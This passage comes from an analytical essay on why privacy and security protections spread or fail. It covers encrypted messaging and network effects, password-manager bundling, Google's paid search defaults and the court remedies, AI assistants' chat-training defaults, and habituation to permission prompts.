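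The company should also vary the question. Half of the active-choice group could see "Encrypt my messages" listed first, and the other half second. Some could read that encryption keeps the company from reading their chats, and others that it keeps the company from detecting scams and abuse in them. If the share choosing encryption ranged from 40% to 65% across these versions, the company should report the range. These results would show which option people prefer, but to learn how much they care, the company would have to attach a price or some inconvenience to the choice.

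### When a few people need a feature badly

A feature that few people value can still be worth keeping, because its total benefit depends on how much each person gains as well as on how many people gain. Suppose encryption is worth 10 cents a year to 99.5% of users and $200 a year to the other 0.5%. Averaged over all users, the smaller group accounts for $1.00 of the yearly benefit (0.005 × $200), about ten times the 10 cents that everyone else accounts for.

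NNEDV's *The Rollback of Instagram Encryption, and What It Means for Survivor Safety* warns that removing encryption matters to survivors of domestic violence and their advocates. Meta once gave special weight to people in danger. According to Anti-Abuse, it made encrypted direct messages available to all adults in Ukraine and Russia in February 2022, early in the war.

People like these may need encryption for only one conversation in their lives, so they barely show up in usage figures. An obscure opt-in setting also serves them badly, because they have to find it when they are already in trouble. If hardly anyone else uses the setting, an encrypted chat can itself look suspicious.

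A few abusers could likewise do enough damage to outweigh a small benefit to millions of other people. To decide whether the Instagram option was worth keeping, Meta would need to know who was using it and what for. Since it couldn't read the encrypted messages, it would have to rely on users' reports and on asking people why they had turned encryption on.

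## Network effects and switching costs

WhatsApp can replace Instagram's encrypted chats only for people whose friends also use WhatsApp. This is a *network effect*, in which a product becomes more valuable to each user as more of the people they deal with use it. A *switching cost* is what a user loses or must redo when moving to another product.

Network effects and switching costs are easy to confuse because both keep people where they are. If all of Alice's friends are moving to a new messaging app with her, anything that still holds her back, such as ten years of old messages and photos, is a switching cost. Someone who bought their first phone this morning has no history to lose, so if they install the app that all their friends use, the reason is a network effect. The two also need different remedies. A tool for exporting old messages would help Alice, but it would not solve the problem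 of friends who stay on the old app.

### When moving is worth the trouble

Suppose a person adopts a new secure messaging app only if:

a + b·n > c

Here *a* is what the app is worth to them on its own, *n* is the number of their contacts who use it, *b* is the extra value of each such contact, and *c* is the cost of adopting it, including any switching cost. They can keep the old app as well, so *c* doesn't include losing touch with anyone. With a = 2, b = 0.1 and c = 5, the condition becomes:

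2 + 0.1n > 5, so n > 30

Nobody moves until more than 30 of their contacts have, and if everyone waits for the others, nobody ever moves.

In a hypothetical group of 101 people who all know each other, each person has 100 contacts. Moving to a new app gives each of them a benefit of 2, plus 0.1 for every contact who uses it, minus a switching cost of 5. If everyone moved, each would gain 2 + 10 − 5 = 7, but anyone who moved alone would lose 3. The group can therefore stay on the old app forever, even though nobody is lazy or foolish and everyone would be better off on the new one. They don't all have to agree to move, because if 32 people move on the same day, each has 31 contacts on the new app and gains immediately. The other 69 then have 32 contacts there, so they follow.

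A much better app can fail for the same reason.

| Change | New value | Contacts needed |
|---|---|---|
| None | a = 2, b = 0.1, c = 5 | More than 30 |
| The app is twice as good on its own | a = 4 | More than 10 |
| Each contact is worth twice as much | b = 0.2 | More than 15 |
| Adopting it costs half as much | c = 2.5 | More than 5 |
| It is worth more alone than it costs | a = 6 | None |

An app with no users can't offer anyone five contacts, let alone ten, so the improvements in the middle rows may have no effect. This would explain why encrypted email can become easy to use and still not spread.

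The model assigns every contact the same value, but most people send most of their messages to a few others. If Ben's partner alone is worth 4 to him, then 2 + 4 > 5, and the two of them can move without waiting for anyone else. Small secure apps may survive this way, used by couples and close friends who never persuade their other contacts to switch.

### Sixty people and their messaging apps

Abu-Salma, Danilova and colleagues (2017), in *Obstacles to the Adoption of Secure Communication Tools*, interviewed 60 people in the UK about which apps they used and why. Fifty said the tools they used most were the ones most of their contacts used. Two had tried Pidgin, a chat program that supports encryption, and dropped it because it was of little use for reaching people.

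Many iPhone owners used WhatsApp even with friends who also had iPhones, although they thought Apple's iMessage was more secure and those friends already had it. iMessage couldn't reach people with other phones, and using two apps seemed like too much trouble for the extra security.

Telegram users had a similar problem within a single app. Telegram encrypts chats end to end only in its Secret Chat mode, which at the time didn't support groups. People who used the ordinary mode for groups tended to use it for everything else too, because switching was a nuisance or they forgot to. One woman had installed Telegram because her father recommended it as secure, but she used the ordinary mode for her conversations. When she needed to send someone a four-digit PIN, she sent two digits through each mode, believing they were separate channels.

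Twenty participants thought Telegram was more secure than WhatsApp but used WhatsApp because Telegram didn't offer calls. Once WhatsApp had encrypted every chat by default, using the more popular app protected them better than using Telegram would have.

Abu-Salma and colleagues conclude that small, separate user bases and incompatible apps are bigger obstacles than poor usability. Participants complained about usability, but it wasn't the main reason they gave up on a tool. Forty of the 60 were students, and a single researcher conducted all the interviews, so the counts are a poor guide to the general public. People can also be wrong about their own motives. The iPhone owners are more convincing than the other participants because they had the app they considered safer on their phones and still didn't use it.

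The interviews also revealed how badly people misunderstood encryption.

| What participants believed or got wrong | Number out of 60 |
|---|---|
| A secure tool can't protect them from a skilled attacker | 58 |
| Couldn't tell end-to-end encryption from the kind the company can undo | 57 |
| The company that runs an app can read all their messages | 54 |
| Ordinary text messages are safer than those sent through chat apps | 53 |
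| Keeping a tool's design secret is necessary for its security | 51 |

Phone companies can read ordinary text messages, so anyone who thinks texts are more private than WhatsApp has it backwards. Beliefs like these lower *a*, the benefit a person gets from a secure app on its own. Someone who thinks any competent hacker can read encrypted messages gets no such benefit (*a* = 0) and would wait for more than 50 contacts to join instead of 30.

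These people cared about their secrets. Ten had invented private codes, some split a message across several apps, and 53 thought the best protection was to tell the other person directly. They took awkward precautions but ignored the secure tools because they didn't trust them. This is better evidence than anything in the surveys of AI users that resignation explains why concerned people don't use privacy tools.

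### Upgrading an app that people already have

WhatsApp avoided both the network effect and the misunderstandings in 2016. It added end-to-end encryption to the messages and calls of about a billion people through a software update that barely changed how the app looked or worked. Users didn't have to persuade friends to move or believe that encryption works. In the model, *c* fell almost to zero, and all the contacts were already on the app. Nearly all of the 60 participants used WhatsApp, although only three could explain end-to-end encryption. Abu-Salma and colleagues advise security researchers to work on protecting popular apps instead of building new ones.

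Users of an upgraded app still have to trust the company to supply the correct encryption keys. WhatsApp's server sends each phone its contacts' public keys, so a dishonest operator or a hacker could substitute a false key and let someone else read the messages. Some apps let two people check for this by comparing a code on their screens. Only one of the 60 participants could explain what such codes are for.

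The owner of the network also has to choose to make the upgrade. Meta completed end-to-end encryption on WhatsApp but abandoned it on Instagram, and in May 2026 EFF was still waiting for the encrypted group chats that Meta had promised on Messenger. Upgrading an existing network can protect a billion people who never asked for it, but if the owner declines, users who want that protection have to persuade their friends to switch one at a time.

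### Connecting separate networks

Another way round the problem is *interoperability*, which lets people using different apps write to each other, as they always have with email. In the model, *n* then includes contacts who never switched. Encryption makes interoperability harder, because both apps have to scramble and unscramble messages in the same way.

The messaging apps that Apple and Google build into their phones both use RCS (Rich Communication Services), a replacement for ordinary text messages. Klosowski (2026), in *Victory! End-to-End Encrypted RCS Comes to Apple and Android Chats*, reports that an iPhone update released in May 2026 added end-to-end encryption to RCS chats with Android phones, on by default.

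RCS works only if the phone company supports it. When Telstra launched RCS for both iPhones and Android phones in Australia, Optus and Vodafone customers were left out, according to Information Age's *Optus, Vodafone users miss out as Telstra launches RCS* (2026). Telecompaper's *VodafoneThree, Google extend RCS messaging to non-Android devices* reports that in the UK, Three's customers already have RCS on non-Android phones, but Vodafone's must wait until spring 2027.

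Gaps like these do more harm on a network than elsewhere. Suppose 70% of people have a phone company that supports encrypted RCS, and a chat is encrypted only if both people's companies support it. If people message each other regardless of phone company, encryption covers only 0.7 × 0.7 = 49% of pairs.

A shared standard also lets a new app reach people who use established ones. Sharma (2026) reports in *GrapheneOS just built its own RCS messaging app* that GrapheneOS, a privacy-focused version of Android, has built an experimental encrypted RCS app that works with Google's app and with iPhones. Its users could message their friends without asking them to install anything. The first version will still depend on some of Google's software, and in practice only people with GrapheneOS will be able to use it.

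The European Union has tried to open WhatsApp to other messaging apps by law. Since March 2024, its Digital Markets Act has required WhatsApp to let them connect free of charge if they use end-to-end encryption and complete Meta's sign-up process. Stan (2026), in *WhatsApp users in Europe can now join group chats from another app*, reports that Meta has named only two partners, BirdyChat and Haiket, both small. One-to-one chats with them opened in 2025. Group chats followed in December 2026, so far only with BirdyChat, which is now called Balsio.

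People on other apps can message WhatsApp users only if those users have turned on a setting that allows it, which brings back much of the problem the law was meant to solve. Suppose Ben is considering Balsio and has 100 friends on WhatsApp, five of whom have turned the setting on. With the model's original numbers, Balsio is worth 2 + 0.5 = 2.5 to him, still less than the cost of 5. More than 30 of his friends would have to change the setting before Balsio was worth using, the same number that would otherwise have had to install it. Changing a setting is easier than installing an app, but few people change settings they have to look for.

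Meta may have good reasons not to let other apps message everyone, since spammers could use those apps too. It could still ask every European user once to choose whether to accept these messages. Encrypted RCS avoids the problem because neither person has to turn anything on.

### Why AI assistants are different

Turning off training in ChatGPT works just as well if nobody else does it, and the same is true of temporary chats and most memory settings. For these controls *b* is zero, so the condition reduces to a > c. If hardly anyone uses these controls, network effects can't be the reason.

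An assistant builds up switching costs. Zou says that conversation history, saved preferences and uploaded files make a user less willing to leave. They matter little to a user who only changes a setting, but one who switches to a more private assistant may have to start again without them.

Suppose Alice has spent five minutes a week for a year telling her assistant about her work and how she likes things done. That comes to 260 minutes, or about $87 at $20 an hour. The average user in Zou's experiment would pay a total of $14.17 a month to avoid human review and training. If a private assistant did neither and was otherwise just as good, at the same price, the added privacy would be worth more than Alice's time after about six months, even if she had to repeat all of that work. If people overstated what they would pay tenfold, it would take about five years, and few would switch.

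Four in five of the American users Zou surveyed had tried a second assistant. In the month before the survey, 86% had used ChatGPT and 77% had used Gemini, so at least 63% must have used both. Fewer relied on more than one. When Zou asked which assistant they mainly used for each of six kinds of task, about 43% named at least two.

The other 57% may feel locked in, or they may have found one assistant that does everything they need. The survey doesn't show which, but its Gemini results count against lock-in. People who mainly used Gemini reported the lowest switching costs, yet they were the least likely to divide their tasks, at 38%, compared with 51% of those who mainly used Claude. If switching costs kept people to one assistant, the group with the lowest costs should divide its tasks the most. However, Gemini's users are also older on average, and the differences could have other causes.

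The 43% is compatible with iPhone owners' refusal to run two messaging apps. The 60 people interviewed did use several apps for different purposes, and half used Skype, mainly for international and video calls, but they wouldn't run a second app just for security. AI users behave in much the same way. Claude is the main assistant of only 7% of them but handles a third of the coding. People seem willing to keep a second tool when it does some job noticeably better. A private assistant's main advantage is hard to notice, because a good answer looks the same whether or not the company kept a copy.

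### Lumo and Confer

Lumo, an AI assistant from the company behind Proton Mail, is a useful test of network effects because people can benefit from it even if none of their contacts use it. Proton promises in *Lumo* that it keeps no logs, doesn't train on chats and encrypts saved conversations so that only the user's device can decode them. People can try Lumo without opening an account, according to Neowin's *Proton launches Lumo, privacy-focused AI assistant with encrypted chats*. If encrypted email is held back mainly because most people's contacts don't use it, Lumo should spread more easily than encrypted email has.

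Thurrott's *Proton Announces Lumo 2.0* reports Proton's claim that Lumo gained 10 million users between its launch in July 2025 and the end of June 2026, which is fast for a privacy product. Proton says its much older email and file storage services have over 100 million users.

The figure is weaker evidence than it looks because it doesn't separate people who use Lumo every week from people who asked it one question and left. Proton could also advertise Lumo to people who already used its other products. If all 10 million came from that group, more than nine in ten of those existing customers didn't try the free assistant. To judge the result, we would need to know how many people use Lumo each month and how many of them were new to Proton. Lumo wasn't among the eight assistants Zou asked about.

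Poor quality may also have limited Lumo's growth. Its best new version, released in June 2026, scores 3.5 times as high as an earlier one on an index of AI ability. Proton's chief executive, Andy Yen, says that for many purposes users can no longer tell the new version from the latest OpenAI and Anthropic models. Yen has a product to sell, and Proton's most capable models require a paid plan, from $12.99 a month. But if Yen is right and poor quality was the obstacle, Lumo should have grown much faster since June. If it hasn't, switching costs, obscurity or weak demand for privacy become more likely explanations.

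Being little known could put an assistant at a serious disadvantage. Among people who had heard of ChatGPT but didn't use it, 54% ranked it among the three assistants they trusted most. The equivalent share was 60% for Gemini but 41% for Claude, compared with 76% among Claude's own users. Some of the gap between Claude's users and non-users must exist because people who trust an assistant are more likely to start using it. Even so, a private assistant from a little-known company, whose main selling point is trust, has to persuade people to trust it before they have used it.

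Lumo now creates switching costs of its own because it has a memory and lets users build custom versions that follow standing instructions. Proton can't read the saved material, but users who leave may have to recreate it.

Moxie Marlinspike, who built the encrypted messaging app Signal, also made Confer, a newer private assistant. He says only users can read their chats. Confer would be a cleaner test than Lumo because it has no email customers to recruit. The most informative figures would be how many people return after a month and how many of them also keep using ChatGPT.

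Constantin (2026), in *Marlinspike says AI safety builds ‘a machinery of mass surveillance’*, reports Marlinspike's view that the big AI companies could build a private service themselves. People could then keep the assistant they already know, as with WhatsApp's upgrade. But the companies check chats for misuse and, by Marlinspike's account, send the worst to human reviewers, which they couldn't do with chats they can't read. Marlinspike wants them to check the AI models for bad tendencies instead. That might catch a misbehaving model, but it is less clear how it would catch someone misusing a well-behaved one.

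### When other people's choices still matter

Some AI settings depend on other people. Alice can turn off every AI feature on her own phone, but her messages also appear on the phones of everyone she writes to. According to a Reuters investigation described in *Meta Muse AI Read Signal Chats Through Android and Mac Permissions* (Laurente-Ticong, 2026), Meta's assistant Muse could read encrypted Signal messages through Android notifications and Mac permissions, without connecting to Signal. End-to-end encryption doesn't protect messages from software that the recipient has allowed to read the screen.

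Portnoy and Klosowski (2026), in *Secure Messaging and AI Remain In Conflict Despite the Promise of TEEs*, point out that secure messaging assumes a conversation is private to the people in it. Groups make that assumption fragile. Suppose one person in ten has an assistant that reads their messages. In a chat between two people, the chance that the other person has one is 10%. In a group of ten, the chance that at least one of the other nine does is:

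1 − 0.9⁹ = 0.61

If nine people in a ten-person group conversation turn their assistants off, the tenth person's assistant still reads the whole conversation. The simple model, in which each extra contact adds a little value, therefore fits this case badly. A single setting for the whole group would work better than ten separate ones, though the members would have to agree on it.

AI assistants have ordinary network effects in shared workplaces. An employee who prefers a private assistant may not be able to use it with the files and projects that colleagues share in a different assistant. Employers can overcome this more easily than groups of friends can, because they can move everyone on the same day. They also pay for much of the software. In Zou's survey, only 28% of the people with a paid Copilot plan had bought it themselves, and the rest got it through work or school.

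An assistant can also depend on a messaging network to reach customers. In June 2026 the EU ordered Meta to give rival AI chatbots free access to WhatsApp within five working days while it investigates whether Meta broke competition law. Meta called the order "regulatory overreach" and said it would appeal, according to The Straits Times' *EU orders Meta to open WhatsApp to rival AI chatbots for free* (2026). People don't need their friends to use the same chatbot, but they are more likely to try one that is built into their phone or an app they already open every day.

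## Bundling, and who decides what comes built in

*Bundling* means supplying one product or feature as part of another that people already use. They don't have to find, choose or install the bundled product, and often they don't have to buy it separately.

Bundled features often come switched on, but bundling a feature is different from making it the default. Instagram came with encryption, but it stayed off until someone turned it on. Firefox, by contrast, has Google as its default search engine, even though a different company makes the browser.

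Password managers are a good test of what bundling does, because people can get much the same tool built in or separately. Browsers such as Chrome and Safari include one, and Apple and Google build them into their phone and computer operating systems. Companies such as 1Password and LastPass sell separate managers that people have to install themselves.

### Thirty people and their passwords

Pearman, Zhang and colleagues (2019) interviewed 30 people in Pittsburgh for *Why people (don't) use password managers effectively*. Twelve relied mainly on a built-in password manager and seven on a separate one, while nine used no password tool. The other two had their own systems.

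None of the 12 people with built-in password managers mentioned security as a reason for adopting one. Nine remembered seeing a prompt to save a password, and seven of those quickly accepted it and gave no other reason for adopting the manager. Another finally clicked "yes" on a day when she was feeling lazy. Almost all of them liked not having to type their passwords.

Only one of the 12 used her password manager's generator. She had started after someone broke into her email and a department store account. Six others used Safari, which also had a generator, but none reported using it. About half of the people with built-in managers who hadn't made a point of using unique passwords relied heavily on one password for everything.

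All seven users of separate password managers generated random passwords for new accounts. But five of the seven had technical jobs, because the researchers struggled to find anyone else who used such a tool. The other two benefited less from theirs. One, who worked in public health, used an old, heavily reused password as her master password. She compared the manager to preventive medicine, which nobody notices when it works: "if I don't get hacked, I don't have a party". The other couldn't memorize her master password, so she kept copies at home, at work and in an email draft.

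### Saving old passwords in a new tool

Larger surveys show the same pattern. Mayer, Munyendo and colleagues surveyed 277 students and employees of George Washington University in February 2021 for *Why Users (Don't) Use Password Managers at a Large Educational Institution*. Of these, 77% used some kind of password manager, and many used more than one.

| Type of manager | Share of participants who used it | Share of its users who let it generate passwords | Share of its users who reused passwords |
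|---|---|---|---|
| Built into the browser | 60% | 13% | 84% |
| Built into the operating system | 31% | 20% | 77% |
| Separate | 18% | 54% | 47% |

Among people who wrote their passwords down, 76% reused them, so the browser's manager did no better than paper in this respect.

The table doesn't show that separate managers make people more careful, because participants who cared more about security were more likely to generate passwords, and they may also be more willing to install a separate tool. The tools' design may also matter. Pearman and colleagues cite a study by Lyastani and colleagues that recorded people's actual passwords through a browser plug-in. In that study, Chrome's autofill seemed to encourage reuse, while people who used LastPass's generator had stronger and less repetitive passwords. Researchers could separate the two explanations by randomly giving some Chrome users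 a more prominent generator.

For *Replication*, Charnsethikul, Fattepurkar and colleagues repeated the survey in autumn 2025 with 437 people at the University of Southern California (USC). This time 94% used a password manager, but only 26% regularly used one to generate passwords. The median participant had random passwords from a manager on 10% of their accounts and unique passwords on 40%.

The rise from 77% to 94% may be exaggerated. The new survey asked about each method separately, which probably reminded people of methods they would otherwise have forgotten to mention. The share who said they sometimes forget a password and reset it jumped from 10% to 75%, which is hard to explain any other way. Only 5% of the employees the researchers emailed gave usable answers, and people interested in passwords may have been more likely to reply. But neither problem explains why so many people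 in the same survey had a password manager but so few regularly used its generator.

Bundling has therefore spread the convenient part of password managers, saving passwords, much faster than the protective part, replacing old passwords with random ones. Saving a password takes one click and makes the next login easier, while replacing one takes longer and helps only if someone steals a password. One of Pearman's participants spent at least five hours changing the passwords on 40 accounts, or at least seven and a half minutes each. The median person in a 2018 study had 80 accounts, which would take at least ten hours at that rate.

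Charnsethikul says in *For Users Managing Passwords, Convenience Beats Security* that people also want passwords they can remember in case they lose access to the password manager. Only 15% of users generated passwords for high-security accounts and 5% for accounts they used often, so the most important accounts often lacked a generated password.

A supplier can make the safest option the easiest by filling in a random password whenever someone opens a new account. Passkeys go further because nobody can choose a weak one or reuse it on another account. Neither does much to protect the dozens of accounts people already have, unless they go back and update them.

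Saving passwords can still provide some protection. One of Pearman's participants liked that 1Password wouldn't fill in his password on a fake site. Jelena Mirkovic, one of the USC researchers, told Ballon that "any password manager is better than none".

### The free manager that few people wanted

USC gives its students and employees a free subscription to 1Password, which would normally cost $35 a year. Only 35% of participants knew about it, and 15% used it. If everyone who used it knew that it came from the university, the share of informed people who adopted it was:

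15 ÷ 35 = 43%

Out of every 100 people, 65 didn't know about the offer, 20 knew but didn't take it up, and 15 used it. By this count, more than three times as many people missed the offer because they didn't know about it as turned it down. If the 65 had been told and had taken it up at the same rate as those who knew, use would have risen from 15% to 43%.

But even after learning about the offer in the survey, only 24% of the people who weren't using the free manager, about 20 of 85, said they wanted it. Even if all 20 came from the group that hadn't known about it, more than two-thirds of that group didn't want it. If everyone who expressed interest had followed through, use would have reached only about 35%. Lack of awareness was the more common obstacle, but most of the people who hadn't known about the offer probably wouldn't have used the manager anyway.

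The most common reason for not using it, given by 74%, was that people were satisfied with what they had. 67% also worried about losing access when they left the university, and 51% thought switching would be difficult. Most people who used it liked it, and 84% would recommend it. But only 28% of non-users thought the university should set it up with everyone's account by default.

Mayer and colleagues expected a free manager to do better, because 71% of people who already used a manager said they would probably adopt one from their university. Charnsethikul compares such answers to joining a gym in January. Part of the gap may reflect a difference between the two universities, since only 48% of manager users at USC said the same.

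When people find a built-in manager good enough, it can be hard to get them to use a better one, even if it is free. This helps explain why companies pay so much to have their products built in.

### What a default is worth

Google pays phone makers, browser makers and mobile networks to make its search engine the default. A company's maximum payment for such a position is roughly:

users × (share who use the product if it is the default − share who use it if a rival is) × profit per user

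Suppose, with invented numbers, that a phone maker has 100 million customers. If Google is the default, 90% of them use it, but if a rival is the default, 65% go to the trouble of switching to Google. At a profit of $40 per user, the default is worth:

100 million × (0.90 − 0.65) × $40 = $1 billion a year

Google would be paying for the 25% who go along with either default. The 65% would have used it anyway.

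*Sources of Market Power in Web Search* (Allcott, Castillo and colleagues, 2026) reports that Google spends $26 billion a year on default positions. A default position brings searches to Google and keeps them from its rivals. Google uses those searches to improve its results, which attracts more users.

Google used both defaults and bundling. It paid Apple and Mozilla, which makes Firefox, to set its search engine as the default in their browsers. It supplied its search app to Android phone makers in a package with other apps, such as YouTube and Google Maps. In 2024 a US court ruled that Google had illegally maintained a monopoly through such exclusive agreements.

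### Paying people to try Bing

Google has long said its competitors are only a click away. If people use Google because it is the default rather than because they prefer it, making them choose a search engine should lead many to switch. Allcott and colleagues tested this on 2,354 Americans who searched the web on desktop computers, 96% of whom mainly used Google. A browser extension recorded which search engine they used.

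When one group had to choose a search engine, only 1.2% of its Google users picked Microsoft's Bing. This result seems to support Google, but other groups behaved very differently.

The researchers offered some Google users $10 to use Bing for two weeks, then made them choose between Google and Bing. Of these users, 58% took the money, and 33% of those who switched stayed with Bing without further payment. That is 19% of everyone who received the offer, compared with about 1% of those who chose without trying Bing first. Two-thirds of those who stayed said Bing was better than they had expected.

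Others were offered $10 to make Bing their default for two days, and nobody reminded them to switch back afterward. Of the 81% who accepted, 46% were still using Bing two months later, or about 37% of everyone offered the money. Among those who stayed, 38% said they preferred Bing, while 42% said they had forgotten to switch back or were too lazy to.

A default can keep people because some never think about changing it and others never find out that they would like the alternative. The researchers estimated that 34% of users are persistently inattentive and that the effort of switching hardly matters. They used these estimates to predict the effects of changing the rules.

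| Change | Predicted effect on market share | Predicted effect on users |
|---|---|---|
| Chrome makes new users choose a search engine | Bing gains 1.3 points | A small benefit |
| Every browser starts with Bing | Bing gains 39 points | A loss worth $73 per person a year |
| Every browser starts with Bing and asks users to choose later | Google loses 15 points | Almost none |

These are predictions from a model, and the experiment didn't include phones. Three of the five authors had worked for Microsoft Research, and another had consulted for Google in litigation.

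The results also reveal a weakness in using active choice to measure demand. People choose what they think they want, and they may be wrong if they have never tried the alternative. Someone choosing between ChatGPT and an unfamiliar private assistant would probably pick ChatGPT, but that wouldn't show which they would prefer after using both. A company could learn more by giving people a private assistant for two weeks and then asking which they prefer.

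The $73 loss is a warning for anyone who wants to impose a safe default, because inattentive people keep settings that don't suit them, including safe ones. This hardly matters if the setting has little downside for them, as with web encryption, but it matters much more if they could lose their photos.

### Why the judge let Google keep paying

In the *Memorandum Opinion* of September 2025, Judge Amit Mehta of the US District Court for the District of Columbia announced remedies that barred Google from making exclusive deals but allowed it to keep paying for default placement.

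Mehta accepted that there were good reasons to ban the payments but thought a ban might backfire. Apple and others would probably have kept Google as the default because it was the best search engine, so Google would have kept its position without paying for it. In 2022 it had paid Apple alone an estimated $20 billion. Companies that depended on the money would have suffered, and Mozilla feared that Firefox could go out of business. Mehta also cited an earlier version of the Allcott study, which predicted that users would be worse off if Bing became the default everywhere.

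The judge also declined to require screens that ask people to choose a search engine, partly because nobody had shown that such screens increased competition. The 1.2% result suggests this conclusion was reasonable, at least for people who have never tried the alternatives.

A commentary in Tech Policy Press argued that the remedies would not meaningfully address the payments at the center of the case. In July 2026, antitrust enforcers asked an appeals court to reverse the decision to allow the payments, according to MediaPost's *Google Search Remedies Too Weak, Feds Tell Appeals Court* (2026). Law360's *States Ask DC Circ. To Ban Google From Paying To Be Default* reports that the states warned Google would remain "free to buy tomorrow's defaults with the fruits of yesterday's anticompetitive conduct".

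Google wants the court to overturn the monopoly ruling altogether. MediaPost's *Google Pushes Court To Reverse Search Monopoly Verdict* (2026) quotes its argument that "competition on the merits never violates the antitrust laws". Both sides asked for a hearing as early as December 9, according to Law360's *DOJ, Google Want DC Circ. 'Priority' For Search Appeal*.

### Assistants that come with the phone

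The restrictions also cover Gemini, because Mehta wanted to stop Google from using its dominance in search to gain an advantage in AI. A second *Memorandum Opinion* (2025), issued by the US District Court for the District of Columbia in December, set out the details. Google had proposed looser rules for its AI products that would have let it refuse to license Google Maps to a phone maker that didn't also distribute Gemini.

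Mehta rejected that proposal. Google may not require a company to distribute Gemini in order to get its other apps, or make payment for one placement depend on getting another. A phone maker could therefore take Google's money for search and still choose a different assistant. Google's default deals must also end after a year, so that rivals get regular chances to bid.

Google objected that Microsoft distributed Copilot in the same way. The judge replied that nobody had presented evidence of this, although Microsoft had built Copilot into its Edge browser and Bing. He added that the aim was to let others compete, not to keep Google level with its rivals.

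Judge Mehta rejected a general ban on Google favoring its own products, so the company can still build Gemini into them. His order also doesn't cover laptops that run Google's ChromeOS.

These rules may give people more choice of assistant without giving them a more private one. Suppose two companies bid to put their assistants on a phone. One uses chats to target advertising and makes $12 per user, while the other does not and makes $4. The first can outbid the second even if people like both equally. Mehta noted that Google could pay more for search defaults partly because it made more money from searches. To justify accepting the lower bid, a phone maker has to believe that privacy will sell enough extra phones to make up the difference.

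Meta builds its assistant into WhatsApp. The EU's order in June 2026 let rival chatbots in, but people still have to look for them. At work, the employer often chooses the assistant, which is how most people with a paid Copilot plan got theirs. An employer may negotiate better privacy terms than employees could get alone, but employees may have little say in which assistant they use.

Someone who uses a built-in assistant without changing anything has accepted two decisions that other people made. A phone maker, app company or employer chose the assistant, and the assistant's developer chose the settings.

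### Why companies want chats for training

One of those settings controls whether the company trains on users' chats. Until 2025, Anthropic generally didn't train on chats from its consumer plans. It then asked users to decide, moving closer to OpenAI and Google, which train on chats unless users object.

Anthropic's two main stated reasons for the change were that the chats would help it detect harmful content more accurately and would make future models better at skills such as coding and reasoning. Competition may be another reason. If real conversations improve a model, a company that doesn't use them may fall behind those that do.

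Outsiders can't easily tell how much the data helps, but research on search engines offers a rough comparison. Allcott and colleagues estimated from Bing's records that having all of Google's data would raise the share of Bing searches in which someone clicked on a result from 23.5% to 24.8%. They consider this estimate more speculative than their experiment. Mehta thought that shared data would help smaller search engines more than Bing, especially with unusual searches.

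In their estimate, quality depends on the logarithm of the amount of data:

quality = a + b × ln(data)

Each doubling of the data therefore improves quality by the same amount. If training on chats works similarly, a company has a strong reason to offer an opt-out switch but not an opt-in one. The table compares three designs with training on everyone's chats, using invented shares.

| How the company asks | Share of chats it can use | Loss of quality |
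|---|---|---|
| It trains unless users object | 90% | 0.11 × b |
| It makes everyone choose, with nothing preselected | 50% | 0.69 × b |
| It trains only if users find a switch and turn it on | 5% | 3.00 × b |

The company loses about 28 times as much quality with the opt-in switch as with the opt-out switch. If everyone has to choose, it loses less than a quarter as much as with the opt-in switch. The comparison assumes that all chats are equally useful, and AI training may not follow the formula at all. But if the formula roughly holds, a company could ask for real consent and still keep most of the benefit.

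The main argument against training on chats by default is that people who leave the setting on haven't necessarily agreed to it. Most of the AI users Zou surveyed didn't know whether their assistant trained on their chats, so they can't have meant to allow it. Chats can also contain private information about friends, patients or colleagues, who had no say.

Companies can reply that most people would agree if asked. That may be true, since more than half of visitors accepted all cookies when the banners weren't manipulative. But if companies believe it, they have less to lose by asking with nothing preselected.

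### When a safe default pays

A company doesn't need to be generous to choose a safe default. It gains from one if:

g × m > v

Here *g* is the extra share of customers who join or stay because of the safe default, *m* is the yearly profit from each customer, and *v* is the yearly value per customer that the company gives up by choosing that default. Suppose training on a customer's chats is worth $1 a year. If each consumer brings in $20 of profit, more than 5% of customers must join or stay because of the safe default for it to pay for itself. If each business user brings in $200, the share only has to exceed 0.5%.

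Business customers are also more likely to notice what the terms allow. A company with 10,000 employees may have a lawyer read them, and losing its contract means losing all 10,000 users. This could explain why OpenAI trains on personal chats by default but not on business customers' content.

A safe default is also cheaper for a company if somebody else bears the cost. Apple's tracking prompt limits what other companies can learn about iPhone users, so it mainly threatens their advertising revenue, not Apple's. A built-in password manager can even help its supplier keep customers. Charnsethikul and colleagues cite research showing that people who switch password managers do much of the work by copying and pasting, although most managers can transfer passwords in bulk. Someone with 80 passwords saved in Apple's manager therefore has one more reason to buy another iPhone.

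A company's incentive not to train on consumer chats by default depends partly on how many people know whether it does. Suppose 10% of consumers would choose an assistant because it doesn't train on chats by default, but only 40% know which assistants do. Then *g* is 0.4 × 10% = 4%, just below the 5% the company needs. If everyone knew, *g* would be 10% and the safe default would be profitable. It would also protect the other 90%, who wouldn't have changed assistants over it.

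## Permission prompts and the habit of approving

A safe default gives little protection if it relies on questions that people stop reading. Anthropic's programming agent Claude Code used to show a *permission prompt*, a request to approve or refuse a single action, before most file edits and commands. The prompts were on for everyone who kept the default, but they protected only the users who read each request and refused the bad ones. A setting that someone changes once keeps working without their attention, while a permission prompt requires a new decision every time, perhaps a hundred times a day.

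*Habituation* is a decline in attention to a prompt or warning that someone sees repeatedly. People may also approve a request because they don't understand it, are in a hurry, or correctly believe that the action is harmless. To demonstrate habituation, researchers therefore have to show that people pay less attention to a prompt as they see it more often, not just that they usually approve it.

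### Android permissions and browser warnings

Early Android phones listed what an app would be able to access, such as the user's contacts, before installing it. The user could accept the whole list or cancel. *Android Permissions* (Felt, Ha and colleagues, 2012) surveyed 308 Android users online and interviewed another 25, watching them install apps. In both studies, about 17% of people looked at the permissions. Of the people interviewed, 42% didn't know the list existed. Only 3% of the survey participants correctly answered all three questions about what particular permissions allowed.

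People who never noticed the list can't have become habituated to it, but ten of the laboratory participants knew about it and didn't look. Three of those ten volunteered that they used to look and had stopped. Another participant used to worry about apps that requested her location, but so many did that she stopped caring. Android showed these warnings for about 90% of apps, so they were almost useless for judging whether an app was risky. Even so, a fifth of the laboratory participants could describe cancelling an installation because of the permissions.

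Browser warnings have a better record. In *Alice in Warningland*, Akhawe and Felt (2013) used Firefox and Chrome data to study how people responded to more than 25 million warnings. The table shows how often people continued to the site despite a warning.

| Reason for the warning | Firefox | Chrome |
|---|---|---|
| The site spreads malicious software | 7.2% | 23.2% |
| The site is a fake that steals passwords | 9.1% | 18.0% |
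| The browser can't verify the site's certificate | 33.0% | 70.2% |

Most people heeded five of the six warnings. The warnings about malicious and fake sites were nearly always right, while certificate warnings often appear because a website's owner has made a harmless mistake. People who ignore a warning that is usually wrong may have learned from experience.

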